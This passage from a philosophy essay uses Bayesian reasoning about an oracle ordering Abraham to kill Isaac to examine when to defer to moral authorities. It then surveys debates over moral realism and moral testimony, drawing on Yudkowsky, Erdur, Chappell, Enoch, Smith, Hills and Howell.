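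(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The announcement makes the killing about a thousand times more likely to be right. Abraham should still conclude that the oracle has almost certainly made one of its rare mistakes, and he should refuse.

Abraham's starting probability is above zero partly because he doesn't know all the facts. Killing a child might be right if it were the only way to stop a plague that would kill everyone else, and an oracle could know about the plague. But then the oracle could tell him about the plague and let him judge for himself.

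An overall accuracy of 99.9% doesn't show how often the oracle approves atrocities. It might make nearly all its mistakes on hard questions about promises and taxes. If it wrongly approved only one atrocity in a billion, its approval would raise Abraham's one-in-a-million chance to 99.9%.

He probably could not learn that an oracle was this good. To be 95% confident that it wrongly approves fewer than one atrocity in a million, he would have to watch it correctly condemn about three million atrocities in a row. He would also have to know that those verdicts were correct, and he can check them only with the same moral judgement that leads him to think killing Isaac is wrong. An oracle that meant to deceive him once could first build up a perfect record.

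A storyteller can avoid all this by stipulating that the oracle is infallible. If Abraham is certain that it is, he must conclude that the killing is right, however unlikely he thought this before, unless he gave it no chance at all, in which case the formula divides 0 by 0, as it did with the transparent boxes. But the stipulation doesn't give Abraham any grounds for believing that the oracle is infallible.

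Suppose Abraham is 99% sure that the voice belongs to an infallible God and thinks there is a 1% chance that it belongs to an impostor, who would order the killing half the time whether or not it was right. God would order it only if it were right, which Abraham thinks has a one-in-a-million chance. Once he hears the order, the probability that the voice is God's falls to (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.5), which is about 0.02%. This reasoning is close to Kant's reply, except that Kant's Abraham is certain that the killing is wrong, so no voice could persuade him.

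People are not always so careful with authorities. Yudkowsky describes a 1966 study by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin, who gave 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua destroying Jericho and killing its people. Of these children, 66% approved of what Joshua and the Israelites did, and 26% totally disapproved. Tamarin gave another 168 children the same story, but with a General Lin in ancient China in place of Joshua, and 7% approved and 75% totally disapproved.

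Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the word "God" can switch off a child's moral judgement, and he suspects that the word "morality" could do the same to an adult. The study is weaker evidence than he suggests. The Chinese version removed Joshua and the Israelites as well as God, so some of the children may have been defending their heroes.

### Supposing that the act really is right

Yudkowsky once proposed asking job candidates whether they would kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do. Those who answered "no" would have to say when they would refuse to do the right thing, and those who answered "yes" would have to say how right it would have to be, and for how many babies. In *The Moral Void*, he imagines morality written on a stone tablet, asks what you would want it to command, and suggests that you might just do that.

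Many philosophers think that the basic moral truths are necessary, so killing babies for fun could not have been right. A conditional that begins "If it were right" is then a counterpossible, meaning that its antecedent is impossible. On the standard accounts, all counterpossibles are trivially true, including both "If it were right, I ought to do it" and "If it were right, I ought to refuse." We therefore can't learn from a person's answer to the interview question whether killing babies is wrong, though we may learn something about the person.

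It may not even tell us that much, because people don't always suppose what we ask them to. Someone who says she would refuse may be picturing a tablet with terrible words on it and a killing that is still wrong, in which case she is refusing to do wrong. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008). He asks what makes a supposed morality a morality, rather than a stone tablet with "Thou shalt murder" on it, if no argument could ever make it appeal to human beings.

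A tablet that has no authority is easy to ignore. But if the tablet correctly states what you ought to do, all things considered, asking "Why should I listen?" is as puzzling as the rescuer asking whether to follow a verdict she had accepted.

Two readers of *The Moral Void* objected that its advice is dangerous. One pointed out that anybody could use "why should I even listen?" to dismiss an unwelcome moral argument. The other said that if the tablet called pain good, he would decide that his intuition about pain was mistaken. He rejected writing a tablet to suit his own intuitions, because a psychopath could do the same. These are good objections to trusting our intuitions whatever the evidence. But the second reader needs a reason to trust the tablet more than his intuition about pain, and Abraham's calculation shows how strong that reason would have to be.

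### Is it immoral to be a moral realist?

Some philosophers use suppositions like these against **moral realism**, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Realists had already used one against their opponents, arguing that if right and wrong depended on our judgements, majority approval would make genocide permissible.

Melis Erdur reverses this argument in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* (2016). She thinks realists must say that genocide is ultimately wrong because an independent reality makes it wrong. In her view, it is ultimately wrong because of the pain, suffering and loss, and it would be wrong whether or not an independent reality made it so.

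Blanchard (2019), in *Melis Erdur's Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, replies that Erdur conflates two meanings of "why". He imagines Newton explaining that a body has stayed at rest because no force has acted on it, and citing the law of inertia. If someone asks why that law makes a difference, and Newton answers that an independent reality dictates it, he has added nothing to the physics and has only told us that he is a realist about physical laws. Similarly, the suffering explains why genocide is wrong, while realism is a view about what kind of fact this is, so the two explanations don't compete.

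Hayward's *Immoral realism* (2019) makes a related objection to **non-naturalists**, realists who think that moral facts have no effects and that science can't discover them. Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* calls such facts "their own thing". Derek Parfit, a non-naturalist, claimed that if there were no such facts, nothing would matter.

Hayward compares this to a baseball fan's remark that if the Mets lose tonight, nothing matters. A fan who meant it would fail everyone he ought to care about. Hayward thinks he would betray his partner just as deeply if he dropped his commitment to her on learning that there were no non-natural facts, since nothing about her feelings or their life together would have changed.

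*Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (Chappell 2019) uses an oracle to set out a dilemma that the philosopher Matthew Bedke raises for non-naturalists. A reliable oracle tells a non-naturalist that most of the things she considers bad share a non-natural property, and that no other non-natural property fits her beliefs better. But torturing animals lacks this property. If she decides that torturing animals isn't bad after all, Bedke thinks she is immoral, because she has let a remote metaphysical fact settle whether pain matters. If she doesn't change her mind, she seems irrational, because this property is the best candidate for what she believes badness to be.

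Chappell replies that it depends on what she is more confident about. He would sooner give up non-naturalism than accept the torture of animals. He also argues that the puzzle isn't special to non-naturalists. In another version, the oracle rolls a hundred-sided die. If the die lands on 100, the oracle uses "F" to mean something other than "bad". Otherwise "F" means "bad". The oracle then lists the things that are F.

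Suppose the listener thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that torturing animals isn't bad, and a 50% chance that a list of something other than bad things would leave it out. If the oracle's list leaves it out, then by the same calculation as Abraham's, the probability that "F" means "bad" falls from 99% to about 0.02%, so she should keep her belief that torturing animals is bad.

But suppose the list fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The listener had given this view a 30% chance, and she thinks a list of something else would fit it half the time. The probability that "F" means "bad" falls only to about 98%, and she should become nearly certain that prioritarianism is true. This doesn't seem immoral, since she has learned something about badness from a reliable source.

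David Enoch, a non-naturalist, replies differently. He accepts that if there are no non-natural properties, nothing is wrong, but he denies that a realist who came to believe there were none would have to conclude that nothing is wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks that minds depend on brains will accept "If I have no brain, I have no thoughts." If a surgeon convinced her that her skull was empty, she would give up her theory instead of concluding that she had no thoughts. Philosophers call this kind of conditional belief **junk knowledge**, because learning that the "if" part is true destroys the reason for holding it.

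Bedke answers that this protects only the moral beliefs a realist holds more firmly than her realism. He is right, but the prioritarian example suggests that leaving her other moral beliefs open to revision does no harm. He could still object that she is revising them for the wrong kind of reason. Chappell replies in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?* that non-natural properties only mark which natural features of the world are reasons. The reason not to torture an animal is its pain, and a non-naturalist can care about the pain itself.

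Hayward's example is hard to interpret for the same reason as the tablet. If moral truths are necessary, his partner's pain couldn't fail to matter in a world otherwise just like ours. We would dislike anyone who stopped caring about her there, but that shows how we want people to care, not whether realism is true. Hayward can reply that realists admit they might be wrong about morality, so they can't rule this possibility out. But then the question is how realists should respond to evidence, which Chappell and Enoch have answered. Golub also concludes, in *Is There a Good Moral Argument Against Moral Realism?* (2021), that no version of the argument is likely to succeed. He adds that non-naturalists may need a particular view of how to form metaphysical beliefs about morality.

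### Caring about what is right and caring about people

A person can want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, or she can care directly about the things that make acts right, such as honesty, fairness and her friends' welfare. Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that good people care directly about these things. He calls it a fetish to care about them only because one wants to do what is right. He was arguing against philosophers who use that desire to explain why a good person's motives change when she changes her mind about what is right.

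If Abraham cared only about doing right, he would have no reason to hesitate once the voice had convinced him that sacrificing Isaac was right, but love for Isaac would give him one.

One reader of *The Moral Void* wrote that he wouldn't kill even if an authority called it right, because he would feel his victims' pain. Another reader asked whether he would take a pill that removed this feeling, and he said no. This suggests he cared about other people as well as his own distress.

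Direct concern for people doesn't tell a person how to weigh a friend's feelings against honesty, and it may not extend to strangers. Joshua's soldiers may have cared deeply about one another, and a wish to do right might have made them ask whether the people of Jericho mattered too. Smith's charge is convincing against someone whose only basic concern is to do what is right, but not against someone who also cares directly about people. A person with no wish to do right would have no use for an oracle that gave only verdicts.

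### Deferring to a reliable adviser

Most moral advice is about less terrible acts. The philosopher Robert Howell imagines an app called Google Morals that correctly answers any moral question. Someone wondering whether to eat a steak can look up the answer. Nobody would mind if she looked up how farmers treat cattle, but many people feel there is something wrong with looking up only the verdict.

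Alison Hills thinks the problem is a lack of **moral understanding**. In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat until a reliable friend tells her that it is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know this, but she can't explain why it is wrong or work out for herself what to think about leather. When she refuses a steak, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right, so Hills would give her less credit. Howell is more concerned with character. A virtuous person's feelings fit her moral beliefs, but someone who relies on the app may feel nothing for the cattle and may never learn to.

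Sarah McGrath thinks realists need to explain why it seems odder to defer to a moral expert than to a weather forecaster, if moral facts are as independent of us as facts about the weather. Part of the answer may be that we can check a forecast by looking out of the window, but can check a moral adviser only by using moral judgement. This is a good reason to be wary of real advisers, but it doesn't explain our unease about Howell's app, which is always right.

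Erdur (2018) used a similar device in another argument against realism. She imagined moral truths arriving in our minds whenever we ask for them. She thinks a realist would gladly accept them and stop reflecting, although morality requires us to stay "wakeful" to life and other people. Weltman, in *On the Alleged Laziness of Moral Realists*, calls this device a telegraph from the moral realm. He replies that realism is a view about what moral truths are and doesn't imply that every way of learning them is acceptable. We might learn that it is wrong to use a new torture device by trying it on someone, but no realist has to approve of that method. Weltman adds that the argument would work just as well against cultural relativists, who could have a telegraph reporting their society's views.

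If Erdur is right about wakefulness, the telegraph may also be of little use. Suppose you ask it whether to lie to Val, intending to do whatever it tells you without thinking about it. Weltman expects it to reply that lying and telling the truth would both be wrong, because you would be doing either one only because it told you to. "You ought to tell Val the truth" is therefore not a stable recommendation for you. It could be stable for someone who had already thought carefully about honesty and loyalty, but she would need it less.

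This is hard to accept when lives are at stake. Weltman considers someone who has very little time to decide whether to kill some people to save others. It seems obvious that she should use the telegraph. If so, wakefulness is not always essential, but Erdur's argument requires it to be. Weltman has some sympathy with this conclusion but points out that a realist could accept either answer.

Enoch argues the same way about ordinary advisers. If a friend's moral judgement is better than yours and you rely on your own anyway, you accept a greater risk of wronging other people in order to do your own moral thinking. Suppose you would be right in 85 out of 100 serious decisions and your friend in 95. You would make ten more serious mistakes by refusing to defer, and the people you harmed would gain nothing from your thinking for yourself.

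This seems decisive when the adviser is more reliable and the decision can't wait. Understanding still matters, though. Eleanor can give up meat today on her friend's word and ask for the reasons tomorrow. Understanding why her friend's usual advice is good will also help her recognize when the friend recommends something terrible.
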